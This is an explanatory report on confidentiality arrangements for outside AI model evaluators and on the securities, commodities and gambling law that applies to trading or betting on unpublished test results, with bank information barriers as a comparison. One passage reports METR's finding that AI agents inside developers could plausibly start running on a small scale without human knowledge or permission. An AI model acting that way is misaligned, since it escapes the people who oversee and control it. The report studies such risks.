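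The UK Parliament has not been able to get the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, again citing the risk of helping other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

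### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights for now. The biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. In July it published a trial review of the same material in the February report. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted February report and 110 pages of supplementary material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could reject or redact the trial review. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very low but not negligible. Anthropic may offer SecureBio broader access after the current review.

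SecureBio's work shows that a reviewer who only reads documents can have as much to keep confidential as one who tests the model. A reviewer with 110 extra pages about weapons risks may never prompt the model, but losing those pages might be more dangerous than losing an access key, because Anthropic can revoke the key.

Accenture differs from other evaluators because it is a consulting company with business clients. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic sees that experience as an advantage.

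It also creates a confidentiality problem that METR doesn't have. Suppose a bank asks Accenture in October which AI model to buy for the next three years, and a Faculty team knows that a much better Claude is due in November. A hint from that team to the colleagues writing the advice would be enough to make the knowledge useful, even if nobody told the bank. Faculty's evaluators therefore need to be separated from Accenture's consultants at least as strictly as METR's team is from the rest of METR.

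Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. In the long run, it wants a pooled fund or governments to pay for evaluation. Neither source of money exists yet, so Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It is also discussing trial arrangements in which nonprofits such as METR would use their own funds.

### Four competitors and one evaluator

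METR also received confidential information from four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

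METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public version, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note. A company could leave the project without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so outsiders can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report took part and dropped out.

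Leaving would not have erased what METR's staff already knew. By mid-March, a few of them had used the best internal models of four competitors and could probably have ranked them, and people bet on that ranking every month. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its public report. This protected the companies but also kept the ranking valuable to anyone who knew it.

The OpenAI extracts restrict the use of OpenAI's information to services for OpenAI, which would make such a project difficult without special terms. An evaluator with a similar contract with each company could not combine the results, even for a report that named none of them.

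### Government testers and early customers

Less is public about the terms for government testing. OpenAI named the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners in the post containing its contract extracts, but the extracts concern other testers. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the British institute without describing any terms. The September dispute over British access to new models suggests that the companies can withhold a model by choice or at the US government's request.

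When the tester is a government body, the most important term of the agreement may be who else in government can see the results. An intelligence agency, and perhaps a finance ministry, would be interested in the same cyber scores as a safety institute. A rule against sharing results with outsiders leaves it unclear whether other parts of government count as outsiders.

Early customers also sign confidentiality terms. The launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview were under a non-disclosure agreement while finding flaws in software that many other organisations also ran. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic loosened the agreement in May 2026 so that partners could share what they found. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could then formally warn smaller banks. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that "no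 entity should be contractually restricted from warning others."

That exception is a useful template because it is narrow. A bank can report a flaw in shared software without revealing the model's benchmark scores or release date. A similar exception would be harder to write for an evaluator whose warning is about the model itself, since the warning may be the confidential information.

### More people will soon hold these secrets

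Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the six companies signed in September.

If each of the six companies hosted two teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, that would add 72 people. That is few compared with the companies' own staff, most of whom already know something about the next model. Unlike most employees, though, an auditor may move between companies and learn about several of them.

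The law will add others. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These auditors may never use a model themselves, but they will probably need to see which tests a company ran, what the results were and when it decided to launch in order to check whether it followed its own safety framework.

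The new evaluators will start work before anyone has agreed on standard terms for them. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have a narrow right to redact, that the evaluator state whether each redaction affects the conclusions, and that a detailed public report appear at least every quarter. Regular publication would also make the secrets less valuable, because a trader has far less time to exploit a finding that becomes public within three months than one that stays confidential for two years.

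The table compares the terms that companies and evaluators have made public. The signed contracts may contain more.

| Term | OpenAI's contract extracts | METR's team inside Anthropic | METR's four-company report | SecureBio's trial review for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Only to perform services for OpenAI | Risk assessment, by a team walled off from other METR staff | Assessing risks from internal AI agents; other limits undisclosed in the summary | Reviewing chemical and biological risks; other limits not reported |
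| Publication | Needs OpenAI's written approval | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | No company approval; each company could redact its own non-public information | Anthropic could reject or redact |
| Retention | Undisclosed | Not reported; the team uses Anthropic's hardware | Undisclosed in the summary | Not reported |
| Duration | Two years from disclosure in one version; longer for trade secrets | Not reported | Undisclosed in the summary | Not reported |
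| Trading and betting | Not named, but the limit on use covers both | No shares in the company under evaluation; betting not reported | Undisclosed in the summary; METR's own policy warns staff about prediction markets | Not reported |

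## When is it illegal to trade or bet on unpublished test results?

An evaluator who bets on a confidential test result has probably broken a contract, and the developer can sue. In the United States, whether the bet is also an offence depends on what the evaluator bought. Securities law covers share trades, and courts have spent decades working out how it applies to them. The law on prediction markets is much less settled. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026 in a case that may depend on whether a prediction-market bet is a regulated financial product.

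### Whom does the trader deceive?

No US statute defines insider trading in shares. Judges developed the offence from the general ban on fraud in Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under that section in 1942. The rule forbids deceiving anyone in connection with buying or selling a security. It covers private companies' shares too, so it applied to Anthropic's staff before the company listed.

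A trader who buys shares without revealing what they know commits fraud by staying silent only if they owe somebody a duty. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printing-company employee who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he handled, then bought their shares. He had no relationship with the sellers, so he did not have to tell them anything.

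A company's directors and employees owe that duty to its shareholders. If an Anthropic researcher knows that an important training run has failed and sells shares before the news comes out, they have defrauded the buyer. In a footnote to *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Court extended the duty to outsiders such as accountants, lawyers and consultants, who get confidential information to do work for the company. An evaluator that Anthropic pays to test its models would fit that description fairly well. A nonprofit that uses its own money and publishes criticism fits it less well, because it isn't really working for the company.

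Prosecutors don't need to settle that question, because they can also use the misappropriation theory, under which the victim of the deception is whoever supplied the information. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he deceived his firm and its client by secretly trading on information they had entrusted to him.

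A non-disclosure agreement can create this kind of duty. Under Rule 10b5-2, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty to its source. However, a promise to keep a secret may not be a promise not to trade on it. A federal judge in Texas drew that distinction in 2009 when he dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban. An appeals court revived the case without settling the point, and a jury later cleared Cuban. An evaluator whose agreement forbids only disclosure could try the same argument. That argument would be much weaker under OpenAI's published terms, which also restrict use.

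Under *O'Hagan*, the offence consists of deceiving the source of the information, so an evaluator who told the developer in advance about a planned trade would not commit this type of fraud. The developer would presumably end the evaluator's access right away.

### What if the evaluator only tells someone else?

*Dirks* is mainly a case about tipping. Raymond Dirks, an analyst, learned from a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, that its business was built on a huge fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares before the public found out. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because his source had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing personally by talking to him. A person who trades on a tip is liable only if the source breached a duty for personal benefit and the trader knew or should have known about the breach.

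The benefit doesn't have to be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court confirmed that giving information to a relative who trades on it is enough. If an evaluator tells a brother about a model's scores so that the brother can buy shares, both could be liable. An evaluator who gives a hedge fund the scores in exchange for consulting fees could also be liable, as could the fund.

An evaluator who tells a journalist about a dangerous safeguard failure, and gets nothing for it, is probably not tipping illegally under *Dirks*, even if someone at the newspaper trades before the story appears. The evaluator may still have broken their contract.

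### How important does the result have to be?

Trading on confidential information breaks Rule 10b-5 only if the information is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. This is hard to judge when the information concerns an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had publicly denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court said the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

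Many facts about an unreleased model are uncertain in this way, because the developer may delay the launch or fix the problem. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model will launch this quarter, and that the launch would raise the developer's share price by 5%. The expected effect is a 3% rise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety failure will force the company to withdraw its main product, and that this would halve the share price. The expected effect is a 5% fall, so the possible failure matters more to an investor even though it is less likely.

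Courts do not do this multiplication, and there is no percentage above which information becomes material. They can also treat an insider's eagerness to trade as a sign that the information was important, so putting one's savings into call options could count against a defendant. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, so a small outlay can produce a large profit. But plenty of what evaluators learn is probably immaterial. A two-point gain on one benchmark is unlikely to matter to an investor deciding whether to buy shares in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

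Under another SEC rule, 10b5-1, a person trades "on the basis of" information if they were aware of it when they traded. An evaluator who sells shares while knowing about a bad result could therefore be liable, even if the sale is to pay for a house. The rule has a defence for people who set up a trading plan in good faith before they learned the information.

### Trading in another company's shares

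An evaluator might trade shares of another company that the new model will affect, rather than the developer's. The leading case on this is *SEC v. Panuwat*. In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Minutes later, he bought call options on Incyte, a different drug company whose shares were likely to rise if investors thought it might be the next target. The shares rose, and he made about $107,000.

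The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. This was the SEC's first victory on the "shadow trading" theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. ArentFox Schiff's *Compliance Officers Beware*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the theory as expanding misappropriation to companies "economically-linked" to the source. The judge ordered Panuwat to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit and the maximum civil penalty, as the law firm Freshfields reported. The Department of Justice did not bring criminal charges.

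Panuwat mainly argued that he had never promised not to trade in Incyte. Medivation's policy banned employees from using inside information to trade in other listed companies, "including" its significant competitors, partners and suppliers, and Panuwat said Incyte was none of these. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the trial judge read the list as examples and also accepted that Panuwat's duty to Medivation could arise from his confidentiality agreement or from the ordinary law on employees and agents. Another firm, Proskauer, explained that any one of these three sources of duty was enough to get the SEC past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial.

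The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the judges seemed to disagree. One thought the policy was unambiguous in Panuwat's favour and called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy". Another suggested that the policy was deliberately broad, and that the SEC might still win despite a faulty jury instruction if there was any evidence that the two companies competed. Akin Gump thought even the first judge's comments pointed to a new trial at most, not an outright win for Panuwat.

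An evaluator bound by terms like OpenAI's would have a weaker defence than Panuwat, because those terms contain no list of companies to argue about. The appeal could still help the evaluator if the court rejected shadow trading more broadly, for instance by ruling that information about one company can't support a case about another's shares. The judges mostly asked about what Panuwat had promised, which makes such a broad ruling less likely.

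### One evaluator, four trades

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests an unreleased model from a publicly traded developer. On 1 March, the evaluator finds that the model discovers serious software flaws eight times as often as its predecessor. The contract restricts using or disclosing what the evaluator learns. The evaluator also learns that the launch is planned for 22 March and thinks there is a 90% chance it will go ahead. The news is assumed to raise the developer's share price by 4% and lower that of a particular cybersecurity company by 8%.

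Buying the developer's shares would be the easiest trade to prosecute. The evaluator has a duty to the developer, would be using its secret without permission, and could expect a gain of about 3.6%. It would be hard to argue that a reasonable investor wouldn't care about a gain that size.

Betting against the cybersecurity company would have a higher expected gain, about 7.2%, but the law is less settled because *Panuwat* is still under appeal. After the market's reaction to the Mythos leak, the evaluator couldn't plausibly claim that the information was irrelevant to the company.

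The information would almost certainly not be material to someone buying a broad index fund, although the trade would still break the contract. Suppose the developer makes up 3% of the fund and would rise by 4%, while cybersecurity companies make up another 1% and would fall by 8%. The developer's gain would raise the fund by 0.12% and the security companies' losses would lower it by 0.08%. The net rise of 0.04% is far smaller than an ordinary day's movement. This reasoning would not apply to a fund that holds only cybersecurity shares, because it could fall by nearly the full 8%.

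The last option is a contract that pays $1 if the public can use the model by 31 March. If it costs 40 cents and the evaluator is right about the 90% chance, each contract is worth about 90 cents. The evaluator's advantage comes from knowing the release date. The test result alone might suggest the opposite, because a developer might restrict a model this good at finding flaws, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Rule 10b-5 doesn't obviously apply to the bet, because a prediction-market contract is not a share, and prosecutors have relied on a different rule.

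### Rule 180.1 and the Google engineer

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. Its Rule 180.1, which dates from 2011 and closely follows Rule 10b-5, bans fraud in connection with these contracts, including misusing confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

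The rule has no real equivalent of the insider's duty to shareholders. Farmers and oil companies use commodity markets to protect themselves against events in their own businesses, and they often know more than the people they trade with. Similarly, a developer could perhaps insure itself against a late launch by betting on the delay, if the exchange allowed it. But an employee or evaluator who secretly placed the same bet would be misusing the developer's information.

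In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory on prediction markets, after the exchange Kalshi disciplined a political candidate for betting on his own campaign and a YouTube channel's editor for betting on its videos. The staff warned that the CFTC could pursue such conduct itself, including under Rule 180.1. The advisory states the staff's position and doesn't bind a court. The editor's position was similar to an evaluator's, since both see a product before the public does and can bet on what it will contain.

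On 27 May, prosecutors brought the first criminal case against an employee of a listed company, charging Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The markets concerned Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the most popular searches. The CFTC filed a civil suit the same day.

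These allegations have not been proven in court. The complaint says that Spagnuolo looked up unpublished results in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and placed bets soon afterwards. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, he allegedly bet first on the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's internal figures changed. That switch would be strong evidence if prosecutors can prove it, because an outsider would have had little reason to change sides at that moment. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the complaint relies heavily on the order of data access and trades. A developer that doesn't record who opened its test results couldn't supply such evidence.

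On 2 September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges. He did not outright deny using internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). His lawyers argued that the bets were not swaps, that the information had no commercial value to Google, and that the US has no authority over a foreigner betting abroad. Polymarket is headquartered in New York, but a Panama-based entity ostensibly runs its main exchange, which is closed to Americans. No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

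The argument about foreign bets matters for AI testing because some important evaluators are British. If Spagnuolo loses on this point, a tester who bets on an American model from London could face the same charges. If he wins, US commodities law might not cover the tester's bet, even though the developer, the model and the confidential information are all American.

### Is a bet on a launch date a swap?

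Rule 180.1 can apply to these bets only if they are products that the CFTC regulates, and prosecutors have argued that they are swaps. The legal definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out when an event occurs, if the event is associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that reading the definition broadly would make a charity raffle a financial instrument.

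A jury may be the first to decide whether bets on events count as swaps, in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army sergeant. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on it. He has pleaded not guilty. Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left the swap question for trial, which could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

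Prosecutors say the Maduro contracts were "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). They may need that argument because appeals courts disagree about prediction markets. In August, the Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to pursue Kalshi over its sports contracts, creating a split between the courts (Law360, *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split*).

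A launch-date contract probably falls between the contracts in the Google and Maduro prosecutions in economic significance. Sidley thought the Google charges might be harder to sustain than the Maduro ones, because Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices while a list of popular searches mainly affects Google. The launch of a major AI model can move other companies' shares, so a bet on its date looks more like the Maduro contracts. A bet on whether a minor update will arrive on Tuesday or Thursday has much less economic significance.

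Van Dyke's lawyer said the sergeant did not think he had done anything wrong, because he had never disclosed details of the raid and had kept to his non-disclosure agreements. Judge Garnett ruled that the defence cannot tell jurors that complying with those agreements is a defence to insider trading. An evaluator who tells nobody about a model but bets on it would have the same problem.

Van Dyke's other main defence is that the information was already public. That defence might work better for some AI bets, because people on social media constantly speculate about launches. Prosecutors would have to show that the evaluator relied on the secret rather than the rumours, which would be easier if the evaluator placed the bet an hour after opening the launch plan.

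### If it isn't a swap

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The charge doesn't require a share or a swap, but the stolen information must be property, and a recent decision made that harder to prove. In July 2025, the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, an executive at the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who had bought works he knew the site was about to feature on its homepage. According to Sidley, the court held that confidential business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business and its misuse causes commercial harm.

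A developer could probably meet that test for a launch date or a strong capability score, because a competitor could use either to plan its own release. The Google complaint makes a similar case for the search list, saying the company could lose readers, advertising revenue and the advantage of a coordinated announcement if the list leaked early.

It is harder to show that a secret about a safety failure is valuable. A developer would prefer that nobody knew its safeguard fails one time in ten, but it can't sell that fact or build a product on it. The evaluator's lawyer could therefore argue that the secret was embarrassing but not valuable. If the contract also turned out not to be a swap, an evaluator who bet on a safety failure might escape both charges.

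Commodities law separately forbids federal employees to use confidential government information for personal gain, which would presumably cover a tester at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The indictment against Van Dyke includes such a charge. But this provision, too, applies only if the bet is a regulated product. Van Dyke's lawyers argue that government secrets are not property under the wire fraud law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). A federal tester who bet on a model could argue the same, and could also argue that the bet was not a regulated product.

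The closest comparison to an outside evaluator may be a KPMG employee who allegedly bet on companies that the accounting firm audits, according to press reports in September 2026. Like an evaluator at a testing company, an auditor works for one organisation and learns the secrets of another. Under *O'Hagan*, a person in that position can deceive both the employer and the client, so it wouldn't matter much that the employee had never personally signed anything with the client.

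### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The listing raised a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years.

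The listing made it much easier to profit from Anthropic's secrets. METR's staff formed their view of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, when Anthropic's shares were still private and hard for outsiders to buy. An evaluator who tests the next model could use an ordinary brokerage account to buy shares or options, or to bet that the price will fall.

Anthropic's employees can now also sell their shares more easily. They were allowed to sell 10% of them on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Listed companies usually limit insider trading by letting staff trade only during set periods, often just after quarterly results. That works less well for an AI developer, because it doesn't release models on the same schedule as its financial results. An employee could sell during a permitted period while knowing that the next model is a disappointment.

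Whether a finding is material also depends on the company's size. A 1% change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $15 billion at the listing valuation, so a single red-team finding will rarely matter to its shareholders. The same finding could be very important to a small security company whose product the model makes obsolete. For many test results, shadow trading may therefore be a bigger risk than trading in the developer's own shares.

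US listed companies must disclose whether they have an insider-trading policy and file any policy they have with their annual report. Anthropic's policy should therefore become public in 2027. Its wording will matter, as Medivation's did, especially if it covers trades in other companies' securities or bets on prediction markets.

### May a developer tell some customers first?

Listed companies in the US are also subject to Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 to stop companies from giving important news early to favoured analysts and investors. If a senior official, or someone who regularly talks to investors, gives material information to certain people, the company must also publish it. An intentional disclosure must be published at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company generally has 24 hours or until the next day's trading opens in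 New York, whichever is later.

The rule applies only to certain recipients, mainly brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who can be expected to trade on the news. It doesn't normally apply to a hospital or software company that gets early access to a model, or to a journalist, a government tester or a nonprofit evaluator that owns no shares.

Some early customers are on the list, though. JPMorganChase was a launch partner for Claude Mythos Preview, and its business includes brokers and asset managers. Amazon, another launch partner, is a large shareholder in Anthropic. Anthropic was still a private company when it gave them the model, so Regulation FD did not apply. It would have to consider the rule if it did the same today.

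Regulation FD has an exception that covers most of these arrangements. A company can share material information with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential, and with people who already owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers. The SEC's staff has said the recipient does not also have to promise not to trade. A recipient who trades may be liable for misappropriation, but the Cuban case shows why a developer would be wise to ask for the promise anyway.

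Suppose a hedge fund gets a new Claude model two weeks before launch to help its analysts write code. Within a day, the analysts can tell that it is much better than anything on the market. If the fund has signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the model's abilities, Anthropic has probably complied with Regulation FD. If the agreement covers only the login details and technical documents, it is less clear whether Anthropic has complied. Anthropic hasn't told the fund any scores, but it has given the fund the means to work them out, and Regulation FD was written with conference calls in mind, so it is hard to tell whether that counts as disclosure.

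Developers can avoid most of the difficulty by announcing a model publicly on the day that early customers get it. Giving customers access before the announcement is riskier, and Anthropic, then still private, did this with Mythos. When the draft leaked in March 2026, the company confirmed that early-access customers were already trying the model, and it formally announced Mythos in April. The company is responsible for a breach of Regulation FD, but the breach is not in itself fraud under Rule 10b-5, so the hedge fund would not be guilty of anything merely because Anthropic had told it too much.

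### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is simpler, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both prohibit using inside information to trade, meaning precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on a price. Prosecutors and regulators don't have to show that the trader breached a duty. The rules cover anyone who gets such information through their work, whatever their contract says about trading.

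This removes much of the argument in *Panuwat*. Inside information can relate "directly or indirectly" to a company, so a test result from an AI developer could be inside information about a cybersecurity firm. The rules apply to securities that trade on European or British markets. Large American companies' shares often trade on German exchanges too, so an evaluator can't assume that a New York listing exempts a trade from the rules.

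The table applies each system to the invented evaluator, assuming that the shares and funds trade in all three places.

| Trade | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's shares | Almost certainly illegal | Almost certainly illegal |
| Cybersecurity company's shares | Probably illegal, but *Panuwat* is under appeal | Illegal if the news would significantly affect the price |
| Broad index fund | Probably legal, because the effect is tiny | Probably legal, for the same reason |
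| Release-date contract | Illegal if the contract is a swap; otherwise it depends on wire fraud | Outside the market-abuse rules unless the contract counts as a financial instrument |

Britain's Gambling Act 2005, which makes cheating at gambling a crime, could also apply to the release-date contract. In April 2025, the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including a former aide to the prime minister, alleging that they used confidential information to gain an unfair advantage in bets on the date of the 2024 general election. A model's launch date is a very similar secret, and British prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that a bet on it was a swap.

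## How do banks keep confidential information from their traders?

A large bank can be advising on a secret takeover while its traders buy and sell the target company's shares, its analysts publish opinions on the company, and its brokers recommend the shares to customers. If the bankers know that a bidder will soon offer $50 for a share that trades at $40, anyone they tell could make 25%.

Keeping quiet doesn't solve the whole problem, because the bank has conflicting duties to different clients. *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) describes this conflict ("Chinese wall" is an older name for an information barrier). The bank must keep its corporate client's secrets and not trade on them, but it must also tell its brokerage customers what it knows about the shares it sells them. Suppose its bankers learn that a client is running out of cash while its brokers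 are recommending the client's shares. Whether or not it warns the customers, the bank breaches one of these duties. It can't simply say that the brokers didn't know, since the law generally treats what an employee learns at work as known to the whole firm.

Breaking up the banks would remove many of these conflicts. But a 1963 SEC study, quoted in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988), concluded that removing all of them would mean giving every investor a broker with no other customers. American regulators let the banks keep their departments together and had them put barriers between the departments.

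### From Merrill Lynch to Section 15(g)

The barrier dates from a case involving Douglas Aircraft. In June 1966, Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell bonds for Douglas when the company told the Merrill Lynch underwriters handling the sale that its profits would be much lower than forecast. According to the SEC, the underwriters told colleagues in institutional sales, who told some of the firm's largest customers (15 of them, according to Time). Those customers sold Douglas shares before the news became public. Meanwhile, Merrill Lynch was buying Douglas shares for other customers without telling them about the lower profits.

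Merrill Lynch settled the case in November 1968 without admitting the allegations, and promised to adopt a written policy. The underwriting department could no longer pass on a client's unpublished information, except to senior executives, the legal department, people working on the offering, researchers whose views it needed, and other firms that might help sell the bonds. Anyone who received the information had to follow the same rule. The SEC welcomed the policy but said it couldn't know in advance whether it would work. It thought publishing the news promptly would be an effective safeguard.

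A barrier that works can also harm customers, because brokers may recommend shares without knowing what the firm's bankers know. In *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill* (1974), customers alleged that Shearson's brokers had recommended shares in a company called Tidal Marine when the firm's bankers already knew the company was in trouble. Shearson replied that its barrier had kept the brokers from finding out. The trial judge rejected this defence, reasoning that a firm that chooses to take on duties to both banking clients and brokerage customers must accept the consequences. The case later settled, so no higher court decided the question. In a brief to the appeals court, the SEC suggested that firms add a restricted list of companies that nobody at the firm could recommend, so that brokers would stop selling the shares without having to learn why.

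Congress made barriers compulsory in 1988. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written rules reasonably designed to stop the firm and its staff from misusing material non-public information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires the same of firms that manage or advise on other people's investments, and their rules must take into account the nature of the firm's business.

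Firms must enforce their policies, so a firm can break the law even with a good policy if nobody follows it. According to Day, a compliance writer, the broker Sidoti violated Section 15(g) in roughly this way.

Neither section specifies what the procedures should contain. Much of that detail came from a memo by the New York Stock Exchange and the NASD (1991), a self-regulatory body for brokers that later became part of today's regulator, FINRA. The best source on what firms actually did is probably a September 2012 report by the SEC's staff, based on examinations of 19 firms, including six of the largest. Office communication has changed a lot since then, but the report records what examiners found rather than what was written in firms' manuals.

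### One merger, from code name to announcement

In an invented example, Alder, a listed manufacturer, asks a bank on Monday 2 March to help it buy Birch, a listed rival. Birch's shares trade at $40, and Alder is thinking of offering $50 each.

The bankers name the deal Project Heron and use that name in files, emails and calendar entries, much as METR uses code names for unreleased models. The code name hides the company's identity from someone who glances at a screen, but a colleague who reads that Heron makes pumps in Ohio and has 4,000 employees can still work out which company it is.

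The bankers also tell the control room, a compliance team that tracks the bank's confidential information and decides which companies go on which list. A trade feature by Grgurich describes what an early control room may have looked like, with one officer in a locked, windowless office checking employees' brokerage statements against a spreadsheet.

The control room depends on bankers to report deals promptly. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) lists a client's request for a specific proposal among the events that often require a barrier. But the SEC's staff found that some firms waited until the client had formally hired them (Pinedo, *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, 2012). If Alder doesn't sign a contract until 16 March, a bank that waits will pay no special attention to trades in Birch for two weeks.

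The control room opens a file and decides whether the information is material. SEC staff wanted firms to write down their reasons even when they judged it immaterial, because otherwise an examiner can't tell whether the firm considered the question or overlooked it.

The bank next starts an insider register, a dated list of everyone who knows the confidential information. The list begins with perhaps eight bankers and grows quickly, because lawyers, credit officers, assistants and the technicians who run the document system may also need access. The bank also uses the register to determine who can open the Heron folder. According to Proskauer, some firms in the 2012 report went further by banning remote log-ins, blocking copies to removable drives and turning off autocomplete for email addresses. Others had put their bankers in locked rooms, but the rooms had glass walls through which people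 could read the documents.

The control room puts Birch on the watch list the same day. It adds Alder too, since a bidder's shares often fall when it announces a large purchase. Only a few people, mostly in compliance and legal, see the list, and the traders carry on as before. If one of them buys Birch shares for a pension fund on 10 March, the trade goes through, and compliance staff check whether the trader could have known about the deal.

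By 23 March the bankers want an opinion on whether Birch's profits will last, and the bank's own analyst knows the company best. But an analyst who gets a call from the mergers team about Birch's debts can guess that a deal is being considered, so the NASD memo advised that a firm may have to bring the person inside the barrier before asking the question. This is called wall-crossing, and at a careful bank, compliance staff approve it before a supervisor contacts the analyst. The bank then treats the analyst as a temporary member of the investment banking department.

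The analyst normally can't publish anything about Birch until the news is out, and that silence is itself a small leak. If the analyst has written a note after Birch's results every quarter for six years and publishes nothing this quarter, attentive clients will notice.

On Friday 17 April, after the market closes, the control room moves Birch to the restricted list, which goes to staff throughout the bank. The bank's own traders and its employees can no longer buy or sell the shares, and brokers can't recommend them. Alder announces its offer before trading opens on Monday.

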